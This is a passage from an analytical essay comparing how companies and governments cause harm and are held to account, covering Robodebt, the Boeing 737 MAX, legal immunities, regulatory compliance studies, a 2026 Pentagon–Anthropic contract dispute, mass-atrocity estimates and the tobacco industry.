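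The scheme relied on "income averaging". Suppose a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Tax office records showed only that she had earned $26,000 that year. The scheme spread this evenly over 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. Her entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight, so the average didn't prove that she owed anything.

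Officials in another department saw the problem before the scheme began. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the Department of Social Services learned of the idea in October 2014 and asked for legal advice. In November it was advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation". But Human Services had made clear that it would develop the proposal alone, and the royal commission later found no evidence that this advice had reached Human Services.

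Social Services did tell Human Services that the law would have to change. In passages that the blog North Coast Voices reprints, the commission found that the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, knew this, and that the proposal that went to cabinet reversed the legal position without explanation. (Morrison rejected the commission's findings against him.)

The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019. By then it had charged people more than $1.7 billion in unlawful debts, according to The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023). A Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the number of people affected at about 433,000. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels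 systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

Responsibility for Robodebt was split between two Australian departments, which resembles the arrangement Tirole recommends. One of them found a decisive objection. Tirole's argument assumes that such an objection will reach the decision-makers, but this one didn't reach cabinet in a form that could change the decision. Ministers also wanted savings, and no department's success depended on sparing people debts they didn't owe. Tirole's strict ministry refuses more money to a manager who has overspent, whereas the pressure to save money in Robodebt fell on benefit claimants, who had no say in the budget.

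Responsibility was spread widely. The scheme continued even though several oversight bodies held inquiries and tribunal members repeatedly ruled against averaging in individual cases. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) notes that the commission also criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. This looks a little like Gailmard's problem of oversight bodies leaving the work to each other.

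But the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, placed much of the blame on deliberate conduct. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) quotes her describing public servants' efforts "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings", and dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Dividing the work better among overseers wouldn't have helped much if officials were misleading them.

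Ordinary staff had fewer chances to refuse than under a manual system. The scheme generated debts automatically, so an official often didn't have to look at the student's payslips and decide that she owed the money.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended changes that would make objections harder to overlook. A proposal to cabinet should state whether the government's solicitor has reviewed and agreed with any advice on whether the law must change. It should also make obvious what the legal risks are and who gave the advice. Departments should record the assumptions behind the savings they expect. These changes would make it harder for ministers to say that nobody had told them about the risks, but they wouldn't prevent a cabinet that understood the risks from going ahead for the sake of the savings.

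### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX was a more fuel-efficient version of an airliner that had been flying since the 1960s. Its new engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS reacted to false readings from a sensor, and two planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

The main congressional investigation of the 737 MAX crashes is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, which is a reason for some caution, but they worked from about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. They blamed the crashes on bad technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and very weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration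 (FAA).

Pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo pushed Boeing to cut costs and keep to its schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). People inside Boeing raised concerns about MCAS. AirInsight (2020), summarising the committee's report, writes that Boeing dealt with these concerns inadequately or dismissed them. A Boeing test pilot had taken about ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a test, and called the result catastrophic.

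DuPont could reasonably expect to profit from its pollution, but Boeing's crashes led to the grounding of its best-selling jet and cost the company billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*). The Boeing engineers who raised concerns were therefore defending the shareholders as well as the passengers, but their objections failed to protect even the people the company was supposed to serve.

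The FAA should have been a second safeguard, but it had long delegated some of its certification work to Boeing employees, who were supposed to represent the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. Tirole describes the managers of a regulated private firm as having two masters, the shareholders and the regulator, and the description fits Boeing's certifiers even more literally.

Experts also lost an internal conflict at the FAA. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) highlights the finding that FAA managers overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Tirole's work on regulators suggests why this kind of influence is dangerous. An interest group has more power over an agency when it benefits from the agency withholding information than when it benefits from disclosure. Boeing benefited from silence about MCAS, although passengers would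 have benefited from hearing about it.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX had complied with the rules. The committee's staff thought this made matters worse, because it meant that a model that met the rules had crashed twice in less than five months.

Pilots were the last people who could have objected, by demanding better training or refusing to fly. But Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reports findings that Boeing had concealed the existence of MCAS from them. Many whistleblowers gave the committee information, but its investigation began only after the second crash.

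## Accountability: who can stop each institution

Engineers at Boeing and officials in Australia objected to plans that ended in disaster, but they couldn't penalize anyone for ignoring them. An institution is accountable to people who can demand an explanation of what it did and penalize it if the explanation is bad. Many people can do only one of these. A newspaper can press a water department for an explanation but can't cut its budget. A customer who switches brands costs a bottling company money, but the company may never learn why she left.

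### Votes, exit and voice

Citizens elect governments and shareholders elect boards. Each citizen has one vote, but shareholders usually get one vote per share, so an investor who owns 30 per cent of the bottling company can often decide who runs it.

Since voters can replace a government only as a whole, they may keep one that has harmed a minority. Suppose a city's old pipes poison 2,000 of its 100,000 residents. All 2,000 can vote against the mayor, but he will win again if most of the others like his roads. Many of the people an institution harms have no vote in it. The farmer whose well ran dry owns no shares in the bottling company, and people who live near a railway yard can't vote out the foreign government that bombs it.

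In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Economists tend to focus on exit, such as switching to another brand, and political scientists on voice, such as protesting or voting.

Hirschman noticed that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's railways gave poor service even though lorries competed with them over long distances. The customers who cared most about service, and would have complained most, had switched to lorries. Managers could ignore the lost business because the treasury covered the railways' losses. Exit puts pressure on an institution only if the institution suffers when people leave, so exit works poorly on one with a soft budget constraint.

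Shareholders can leave a company more easily than citizens can leave a country. A shareholder can sell her shares in seconds, while a citizen may have to give up her job, her language and her relatives, and needs another country to let her in. Moving to the next town is easier than emigrating, so the possibility of leaving restrains local governments more than national ones. It does little for people who never chose to deal with the institution, such as DuPont's neighbours, who were not its customers and so could not stop buying from it.

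### Courts and the two legal shields

People who have no vote in an institution and buy nothing from it can sometimes sue it. DuPont's neighbours eventually did, and DuPont had to pay. But the law limits, in different ways, what victims can recover from companies and from governments.

Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose what they paid for their shares, but the company's creditors and victims can't take the owners' houses. Suppose a chemical company with assets of $10 million has an accident that does $50 million of harm. Even if a court awards the victims everything the company owns, they still bear $40 million of the loss.

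This also affects decisions before the accident. If a $2 million safety valve would remove a one-in-ten chance of the accident, it would prevent $5 million of harm on average. The owners have only $10 million to lose, so the valve is worth only $1 million to them, and they won't buy it. The rule has a large benefit, though, because few people would invest in a company run by strangers if its debts could ruin them.

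The doctrine of sovereign immunity bars anyone from suing the government itself without its consent. Most democracies have consented to many kinds of lawsuit. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets a pedestrian sue the government if a careless postal driver runs her over. But the act keeps the government immune for policy choices, combat in wartime and injuries suffered abroad.

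The policy exception can cover very serious harm. In the 1950s, the US government exploded nuclear bombs in the Nevada desert, and fallout reached towns downwind. In 1984, a federal judge found that the government had been negligent and awarded damages in ten cases of cancer or leukaemia. An appeals court reversed him in 1987 because it regarded the decisions about the tests as policy choices. The victims got money after Congress chose to set up a compensation fund in 1990, whereas DuPont's neighbours could sue the company without its consent.

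Defenders of immunity point out that taxpayers would pay the damages, and that judges might end up making policy through the damages they award. American courts can often order an agency to stop doing something unlawful even where immunity prevents them from making it pay for the harm it has already done.

### Disclosure, insolvency and personal liability

Outsiders can't demand an explanation for something they don't know about. Companies listed on a stock exchange must publish audited accounts and tell investors about important risks, but these rules protect investors, and a risk to a company's neighbours may not affect its share price much. Governments must often disclose more. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request documents from a federal agency, but not from a private company. DuPont's internal papers came out through lawsuits instead. But governments can withhold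 military and intelligence secrets, so the public learns least about some of the most dangerous things governments do.

Insolvency removes a company's managers without anyone having to prove that they did something wrong. A country that can't pay its debts may suffer badly, but no court can close it or sell its army. Argentina, for example, continued to collect taxes after it defaulted in 2001. Insolvency is a crude form of accountability, because it punishes losing money whether or not anyone was harmed, and it can leave a company's victims without compensation.

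When an institution pays a fine, shareholders or taxpayers bear most of the cost, and the people who made the decision may pay nothing. Holding those people personally liable is supposed to solve this, but prosecutors have to prove what a particular person knew, which is difficult when hundreds of people each knew a little. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge over the 737 MAX. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

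Government officials have extra legal protection. An American who sues a police officer for violating her constitutional rights must usually show that earlier cases had clearly established the right. Even if she wins, the officer's employer normally pays. In 2024, the US Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts.

### Can a government regulate itself?

James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal argued in a 1977 essay that a public agency facing an inconvenient rule could turn to allies in the legislature, the courts and interest groups, and would often get an exemption. They wrote that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible", so people who wanted more regulation might have to let private companies run services.

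The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency that runs dams and power stations, fits their argument. It resisted two environmental laws to build the Tellico Dam and lost a series of administrative disputes and court cases, but Congress then exempted the dam.

For decades, researchers studied the question mainly through cases like this one. Konisky and Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* instead compares thousands of public and private facilities that provide the same service under the same rules. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities serving at least 10,000 people under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power plants, 18 per cent of the hospitals and 89 per cent of the water utilities.

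Public and private facilities differ in other ways that could affect their records. Konisky and Teodoro therefore adjusted for the state, the year, the facility's record the previous year, earlier action by regulators, and the racial make-up, poverty, income and unemployment of the surrounding county. For plants and hospitals, they also adjusted for whether the site was a major source of pollution. For water utilities, they also adjusted for the number of people served, the age of the system, and whether the water came from underground or from a wholesaler.

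Public facilities broke the rules more often on all four measures:

| | Extra violations at public facilities | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Plants and hospitals breaking any air rule in a year | about 1 percentage point | 9% |
| Plants and hospitals with high-priority air violations | about 1 percentage point | 20% |
| Health violations per water utility per year | 0.02 | 14% |
| Monitoring violations per water utility per year | 0.18 | 29% |

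A high-priority violation usually means a facility exceeded its pollution limits, often persistently. A water utility commits a health violation if its water contains too much of a contaminant or it fails to treat the water as required. Monitoring violations include taking too few samples and failing to tell customers about a problem. Konisky and Teodoro think monitoring violations are better evidence about a utility's managers, since a utility can have a health violation because the river it draws from was already dirty.

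Regulators also seemed to treat public violators more gently. They were about 20 per cent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital than a private one. Public plants and hospitals were only 1 per cent less likely to receive any sanction, and public water utilities were only about 3 percentage points less likely to face formal enforcement.

### Why public facilities might comply less

Konisky and Teodoro assume that managers of public and private utilities comply with a rule when they would lose less by complying than by breaking it. A new filter costs the same whoever buys it, but a private utility can often pass the cost on to its customers, with a regulator's approval. The head of a city water department has to persuade a council to raise bills, perhaps just before an election. She may also lose less by delaying, because her customers can't easily go elsewhere, the city is unlikely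 to close her department, and politicians may help her appeal against a penalty.

The regulator has reasons to be lenient too. If it fines the city $1 million, the households that drank the bad water may pay the fine through their bills. The regulator can threaten to close a company and let a competitor take over, but Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, observe that the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business.

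These explanations are plausible, but the study measured violations and penalties, not the reasons for them. Ownership also isn't random, since cities may run the water systems that companies don't want. Countywide figures can miss a poor district with old pipes. Many of the private hospitals were probably non-profits, so the comparison is between public and private ownership, and only partly between public service and profit.

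The results were also less clear when Konisky and Teodoro expanded their main sample to include every kind of large air polluter. Public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Among the three results on penalties, only the one for fines was significant. The water result was not, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 18 per cent of the time if ownership made no difference. Konisky and Teodoro argue that it still counts because their data cover almost every violation, but luck partly determines which utilities a regulator punishes in a given year.

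Unreported violations are another problem, but they may bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If state officials overlook more violations at public utilities than at private ones, the real gap is larger than the recorded one.

In 2008, the economists Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec studied drinking water violations and concluded that ownership made little difference when other things were equal. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the earlier analysis did find several differences, and that its results broadly agree with their own after allowing for differences in method. The two pairs may disagree partly about what counts as "little". An extra 0.02 health violations a year is one more violation per utility every 50 years, or about 76 more a year across the 3,797 public utilities in the sample. A national regulator probably shouldn't ignore this difference, though a resident choosing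 between two towns reasonably could.

The study gives some support to Wilson and Rachal, but the differences are far too small to show that governments can't regulate themselves. Most public facilities had no recorded violation in a typical year. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky says privatisation could be one solution but can bring its own problems, including a loss of accountability. A government could also help its agencies pay for improvements or give regulators more reason to pursue agencies that violate the rules.

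### Nobody above the state

Most of the public bodies in the study were local, so they answered to a state or federal regulator. A national government has no regulator above it. If a company ignores a court order, officials can eventually seize its bank accounts, but the officials who would have to enforce an order against a national government work for that government.

International courts can't reliably stop governments. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours, and that it owed compensation. The United States refused to comply and vetoed a United Nations resolution calling on it to do so.

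A company answers to a state above it, whereas a state answers to its own parts and its own citizens. Judges, legislators and civil servants can still restrain a government, for the reasons that internal conflict sometimes protects outsiders. But this works only while enough people inside the government accept that the judges' orders bind them. (Some companies are stronger than the states that are supposed to control them. A mining company may have better lawyers than a poor country's environment ministry, and it can threaten to leave.)

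### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the US Department of War (the Pentagon) used its powers against a supplier, the AI company Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for the department forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

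According to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Hegseth told Anthropic in February that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Donald Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The government usually applies the label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

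The California court agreed that the department, like any customer who dislikes a supplier's terms, was free to buy from somebody else. But a private customer can't order the supplier's other customers to stop buying from it too.

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government had justified its action only with a four-page memo and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also thought the threat to declare Anthropic essential to national security was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

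On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The majority held that the 2018 law behind this designation covers any supplier that might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, even with good intentions. Anthropic said it had no way to switch Claude off remotely. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and the department can't use old versions forever. It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI.

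Both rulings can stand, because the two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the government's motive. The majority's account explains fairly well why the government would keep Claude out of military systems. But Lin also had to consider the order that stopped contractors from dealing with Anthropic on non-military matters, and a worry about software in military systems doesn't explain that order.

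At the appeal hearing, two of the judges suggested that AI's unpredictability helped justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Given the government's concession in California, that reason would apply equally to Anthropic's competitors.

Either side of this dispute can appeal to accountability. Voters chose the president, who chose Hegseth, whereas Anthropic's executives are open to Friedman's complaint that nobody elects executives. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

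Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had accepted that the department makes military decisions and had offered to help it move to another supplier. Hegseth had said there were many. A company that refuses to sell on certain terms doesn't stop an elected government from pursuing its policy, as long as the government can buy elsewhere. If only one company could supply the product, the government's case would be much stronger.

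Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the ruling could also make contractors more careful about publicising their disputes with the department.

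Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In April, the appeals court had declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin's ruling set the California designation aside and blocked the government from enforcing its bans, but it didn't order anyone to compensate Anthropic for the lost business.

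On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

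### Authoritarian states

Anthropic could at least sue the government and win one of its cases. In an authoritarian state, the ruler usually controls the courts as well as the police. Russia arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, in 2003, after he had funded opposition parties. It then used huge tax claims to break up the company. In 2014, an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay Yukos's former majority shareholders about $50 billion. Russia refused, and the shareholders have spent years trying to seize Russian property abroad.

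Officials in authoritarian states may still be strictly accountable to their superiors, as were the Chinese officials who risked losing promotion over accidental deaths. But their superiors depend on the officials' own reports, and without a free press or independent courts, they have few ways to discover when figures are false. Residents who know about a dangerous factory can complain, but they may be punished for it, and they can't vote the officials out.

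A dictator is mainly accountable to the people close enough to remove him. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means after the Second World War and found that government insiders had removed about two-thirds of them. A dictator who fears a coup has good reason to keep his generals content, even if this harms the public.

Citizens can sometimes force change through exit and voice together. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 after more than two and a half million people had left for the West. For years afterwards, it expelled troublesome critics or let them leave, which weakened the opposition at home. In 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria and thousands of East Germans escaped. Hirschman later argued that these departures strengthened voice because they alarmed people who wanted to stay and helped to bring them onto the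 streets. The government opened the Wall that November and lost power in a free election the following March.

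## Power and the scale of harm

Governments can use force in ways that almost no company could attempt. Until 1989, East German guards had orders to shoot people who tried to cross the Berlin Wall. A phone company can offer discounts to customers who are leaving for a rival, but it cannot force them to stay. Companies have nonetheless contributed to tens of millions of deaths without forcing anyone.

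### Side effect, means and purpose

Harm is a side effect if the institution's plan would work just as well if nobody were hurt. DuPont wanted to sell Teflon and would have been glad to learn that PFOA was harmless. Harm is a means if the plan works by hurting people. A government that burns crops so that farmers can't feed rebels needs the farmers to go short of food, but it would leave them alone if the rebels surrendered. Harm is the purpose if the institution wants the victims hurt or dead and will sacrifice other goals to make that happen. Nazi Germany went on deporting and murdering Jews while it was losing a war and was short of both workers and trains.

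Companies mostly cause harm as a side effect, and they use it as a means when that is profitable. Harm is seldom their purpose, because they need to make a profit. Governments cause harm in all three ways. For example, the fallout from the Nevada bomb tests was a side effect, while Colombian soldiers murdered civilians to earn rewards.

Outsiders often struggle to tell whether harm is a means or a purpose. *Mass Atrocities and their Prevention* (Anderton and Brauer, 2019) reviews evidence that perpetrators respond to costs, including a study in which Yuri Zhukov compared 2.65 million Soviet arrest records with railway maps. People who lived far from a station or a labour camp were more likely to receive a punishment other than resettlement, such as prison or the loss of their property. This fits a ruler who used resettlement to keep his opponents weak, but it also fits one who simply hated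 them, since he too would have had to pay to transport them.

Killers may also have different aims from the people who organise them. Hoeffler (2016), in *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities*, describes a survey of north-western Rwanda from before the 1994 genocide. The researchers had identified only one resident as Tutsi, the group the organisers wanted to destroy, but about 5 per cent of the residents died in the violence. Many of the dead had owned more land than their neighbours or had a reputation as troublemakers.

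### What a large harm needs to continue

A harm that lasts for years needs a motive and money. It needs force if the victims would otherwise resist or leave, and secrecy if other people would object. It can continue only if no one is both willing and able to veto it.

| | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Usually profit | Security, ideology, territory, staying in office, or money |
| Money | Customers and investors | Taxes and borrowing |
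| Force | Private guards, within the law | Police, prisons and an army |
| Secrecy | Confidential files, until a court orders their release | Secrecy laws and, in some countries, censorship |
| Possible veto | Directors, regulators, courts, police | Its own courts, legislators and staff |

In 1919, the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. A mining company can hire guards, but the state decides what they may do and can arrest them if they do more. Force matters most when the victims know what is happening to them. DuPont didn't need force to contaminate its neighbours' water, because they didn't know about the contamination.

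Governments can also make people work for them. A company that needs 10,000 people for a job that may kill them has to pay whatever they demand, and might find that the job isn't worth doing. A government can conscript soldiers and imprison those who refuse, which makes any war cheaper to fight, justified or not. The United States drafted about 10 million men around the time of the Second World War.

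Control of information can recruit killers as well as hide what they do. Hoeffler describes research by David Yanagizawa-Drott on radio propaganda in Rwanda, where hills block the signal to some villages and not others. Militia violence was worse in villages that could hear broadcasts against the Tutsi, and it spread from them to their neighbours. (The station was nominally private but had close ties to the ruling elite.)

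Even a government with an army needs people who will obey it. In Bosnia and Rwanda, according to research that Hoeffler cites, leaders found it hard to make regular soldiers kill civilians, so they recruited thugs, some straight from prison. Another study estimated that about 10 per cent of the perpetrators in Rwanda caused 83 per cent of the deaths. A leader who can replace those who refuse may therefore need only a few willing killers.

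Taxes let a government pay for cruelty that earns it nothing, but a government that depends on taxes also needs people alive and working. Hoeffler finds some evidence that governments and rebels are more likely to attack civilians when they have other sources of money. Several studies, for instance, link oil and diamonds to mass killing. African countries that received more foreign aid also appeared to have more violence against civilians, although donors may have sent aid to places that were already violent.

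### How many people have governments killed?

The political scientist Rudolph Rummel produced the best-known estimates. He coined the word "democide" for the intentional killing of unarmed people by government agents carrying out policy or orders. He included deaths from famines that governments caused deliberately and from reckless treatment in labour camps. He left out soldiers who died in battle and civilians who died in attacks aimed mainly at military targets, so he would not count the 200 residents whom the high-flying air force expected to kill near the railway yard.

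Rummel first estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1986. His *20th Century Democide* explains why he later raised his figure for the whole century from 174 million to 262 million. He decided to add 38 million deaths from the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962, which he had previously excluded, and 50 million deaths in colonies. These additions make up about a third of the final total.

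Harff (2017), in *The Comparative Analysis of Mass Atrocities and Genocide*, repeats her earlier criticism that Rummel's chosen figures were almost always skewed towards the highest guesses. But she also defends him on the grounds that killers rarely keep honest counts and that he reported the range of estimates for each case. Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, found that Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia were much too high and rested largely on hearsay and on claims by highly biased writers.

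Rummel assumed that overestimates and underestimates would tend to cancel out, but Dulić disputes this. Suppose, as an invented example, that careful studies put the deaths in a massacre at between 8,000 and 12,000, while an exile's pamphlet claims 100,000. The midpoint between the lowest and highest figures is then 54,000. No underestimate could offset the pamphlet's error, because an estimate can't go below zero deaths.

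Evidence from the opened Soviet archives also suggested that Rummel's figures were too high. He attributed nearly 43 million deaths to Stalin's rule, whereas the historian Timothy Snyder estimated in 2011 that 6 to 9 million civilians were killed.

Anderton and Brauer give a more cautious estimate of about 100 million deaths, based on several combined databases of episodes since 1900 in which at least 1,000 civilians died. That is still around three times the toll of natural disasters over roughly the same period. Their total depends heavily on a few cases. Their scores for the six largest (two in China, two in the Soviet Union and one each in Germany and Japan) imply about 73 million deaths, including some 35 million in China from 1949 onwards. Halving that last figure would cut the total by more than a sixth.

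Anderton and Brauer count 36 mass atrocities by states and 39 by other groups between 1989 and 2017, but the states killed about 1.9 million people and the other groups about 250,000. In 2025, other groups did most of the killing. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) recorded around 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence against civilians, the most since 1994. In *Conflict Trends*, Rustad (2026) attributes almost 5,900 of them to governments. The main cause of the high toll was a series of massacres after a paramilitary alliance captured the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

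That alliance's main force, the Rapid Support Forces, grew out of militias that the Sudanese government had armed and then made part of the state. The killings in El Fasher are evidence that groups other than governments commit mass murder, but not that they do so without any government involvement.

### Does the type of government matter?

Rummel blamed unchecked power, writing that "power kills, and absolute power kills absolutely". He attributed most of the deaths to communist, fascist and other dictatorships. Harff objects that many dictatorships don't commit mass murder. Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states, but its executions number only in the hundreds. Sri Lanka, by contrast, was a democracy in 1989 and 1990, when military squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 members and suspected supporters of a rebel movement. In her view, power permits mass killing but doesn't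 cause it. The causes she emphasises include elites drawn from an ethnic minority and ideologies that exclude some groups.

She still found a large difference between autocracies and democracies in her own statistical work on countries that had suffered a "state failure", such as a civil war or an illegitimate change of regime. When the other risk factors were also present, autocracies were about three and a half times as likely to go on to commit genocide or massacre political opponents.

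Hoeffler surveys several studies that link democracy to less mass killing and some that find no strong link. Frank Wayman and Atsushi Tago ran the same analysis on two datasets and found that regime type mattered with Rummel's figures but not with Harff's. They suggest that autocracies, and communist ones especially, are more prone to indiscriminate killing, which Rummel counts and Harff doesn't. Alternatively, Rummel's figures may exaggerate killing by communist governments in particular, which would produce the same result. Democracies also tend to be richer, and in one study the effect of democracy disappeared once the researchers accounted for income.

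Aydin and Gates, also in Hoeffler's survey, argue that constitutional limits on the executive matter more than the general label "democracy". This more precise version of the claim seems more promising, and it fits the idea that a harm continues when nobody can veto it. The official mandate is also a poor explanation of harm on its own, since nearly every government, murderous or not, claims to serve its people.

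Limits on the executive may protect foreigners less, since they have no vote. Rummel's preliminary estimate was that democracies had killed some 2 million foreigners in cold blood.

### Nuclear weapons

Only states have built nuclear arsenals, and nine of them hold about 12,000 warheads between them. Private contractors make many of the missiles but have no authority to launch them.

A company would have struggled to build the first atomic bombs. The Manhattan Project cost the US government about $2 billion, employed some 130,000 people at its peak, and had no customers. Most of its workers didn't know what they were making, and very few members of Congress knew what the money was for. The bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year.

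Governments have since kept nuclear weapons mainly as a threat. The harm is a means of deterrence, and the threat works best if nobody has to carry it out. But a threat that has to be believable can also lead to an attack by mistake, and an American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. In October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine near Cuba thought that war might have started and considered firing a nuclear torpedo. By the usual account, another senior officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to consent.

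In 2022, researchers led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. No company has ever been able to set off a comparable disaster within hours. Such estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about smoke and harvests, and nobody knows how likely the war is.

### The tobacco companies

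The tobacco industry probably has the worst record of any for-profit industry. Tobacco contributed to 100 million deaths in the twentieth century, according to Asma, Song and colleagues (2014), in *CDC Grand Rounds*. Between a third and a half of lifetime users die from it. World cigarette consumption rose from about 10 billion in 1880 to 5.9 trillion in 2009. More than 8 million people now die each year from tobacco-related causes, as Gannon, Bach and colleagues (2023) note in *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*.

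In 1939, two surgeons published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, and stronger studies followed in 1950. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024) describes the industry's response. In 1954, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Hill persuaded them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, because they could use it to create doubt.

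Cigarette companies only needed to create doubt about the harm of smoking. Doubt gave smokers who found it hard to quit a reason to wait until the scientists agreed, even if they didn't believe cigarettes were safe. The companies also paid for research that drew attention away from smoking. Proctor (2014), in *Cigarette Disinformation*, credits this funding with ten Nobel prizes.

Tobacco companies used similar methods on governments. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) discusses a 1989 planning document written for a major British-based company. The document showed that tobacco companies knew voluntary limits on marketing didn't work, and promoted them partly to prevent effective laws. Industry programmes to discourage young people from smoking had the same purpose, and either had no effect or increased smoking.

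The US government sued the main tobacco companies for fraud in 1999. In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had known for at least 50 years that smoking caused disease, and had concealed research showing that nicotine was addictive (SourceWatch's *The U.S. Government's racketeering case against Big Tobacco*). She ordered them to publish corrections, including one about designing cigarettes to deliver the optimum amount of nicotine (Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*). The companies appealed, and the corrections didn't appear until 2017 and 2018 (American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*).

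For the tobacco companies, smoking deaths were a side effect of selling cigarettes, since each death lost them a customer. They relied on addiction to keep people buying. They didn't need force, and their customers paid for the cigarettes that harmed them. The companies kept their internal files secret until American lawsuits made the files public in the 1990s.

Governments could have acted much earlier, but they also had a financial interest in tobacco. Berridge (2006) finds in *The policy response to the smoking and lung cancer connection* that the tobacco industry's role and the financial importance of tobacco partly shaped the initial response in the 1950s. Some governments, including China's, sold cigarettes through state monopolies. People in China smoked 38 per cent of the world's cigarettes in 2009. The 100 million deaths therefore can't all be attributed to companies seeking profit.

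### Can the two records be compared?

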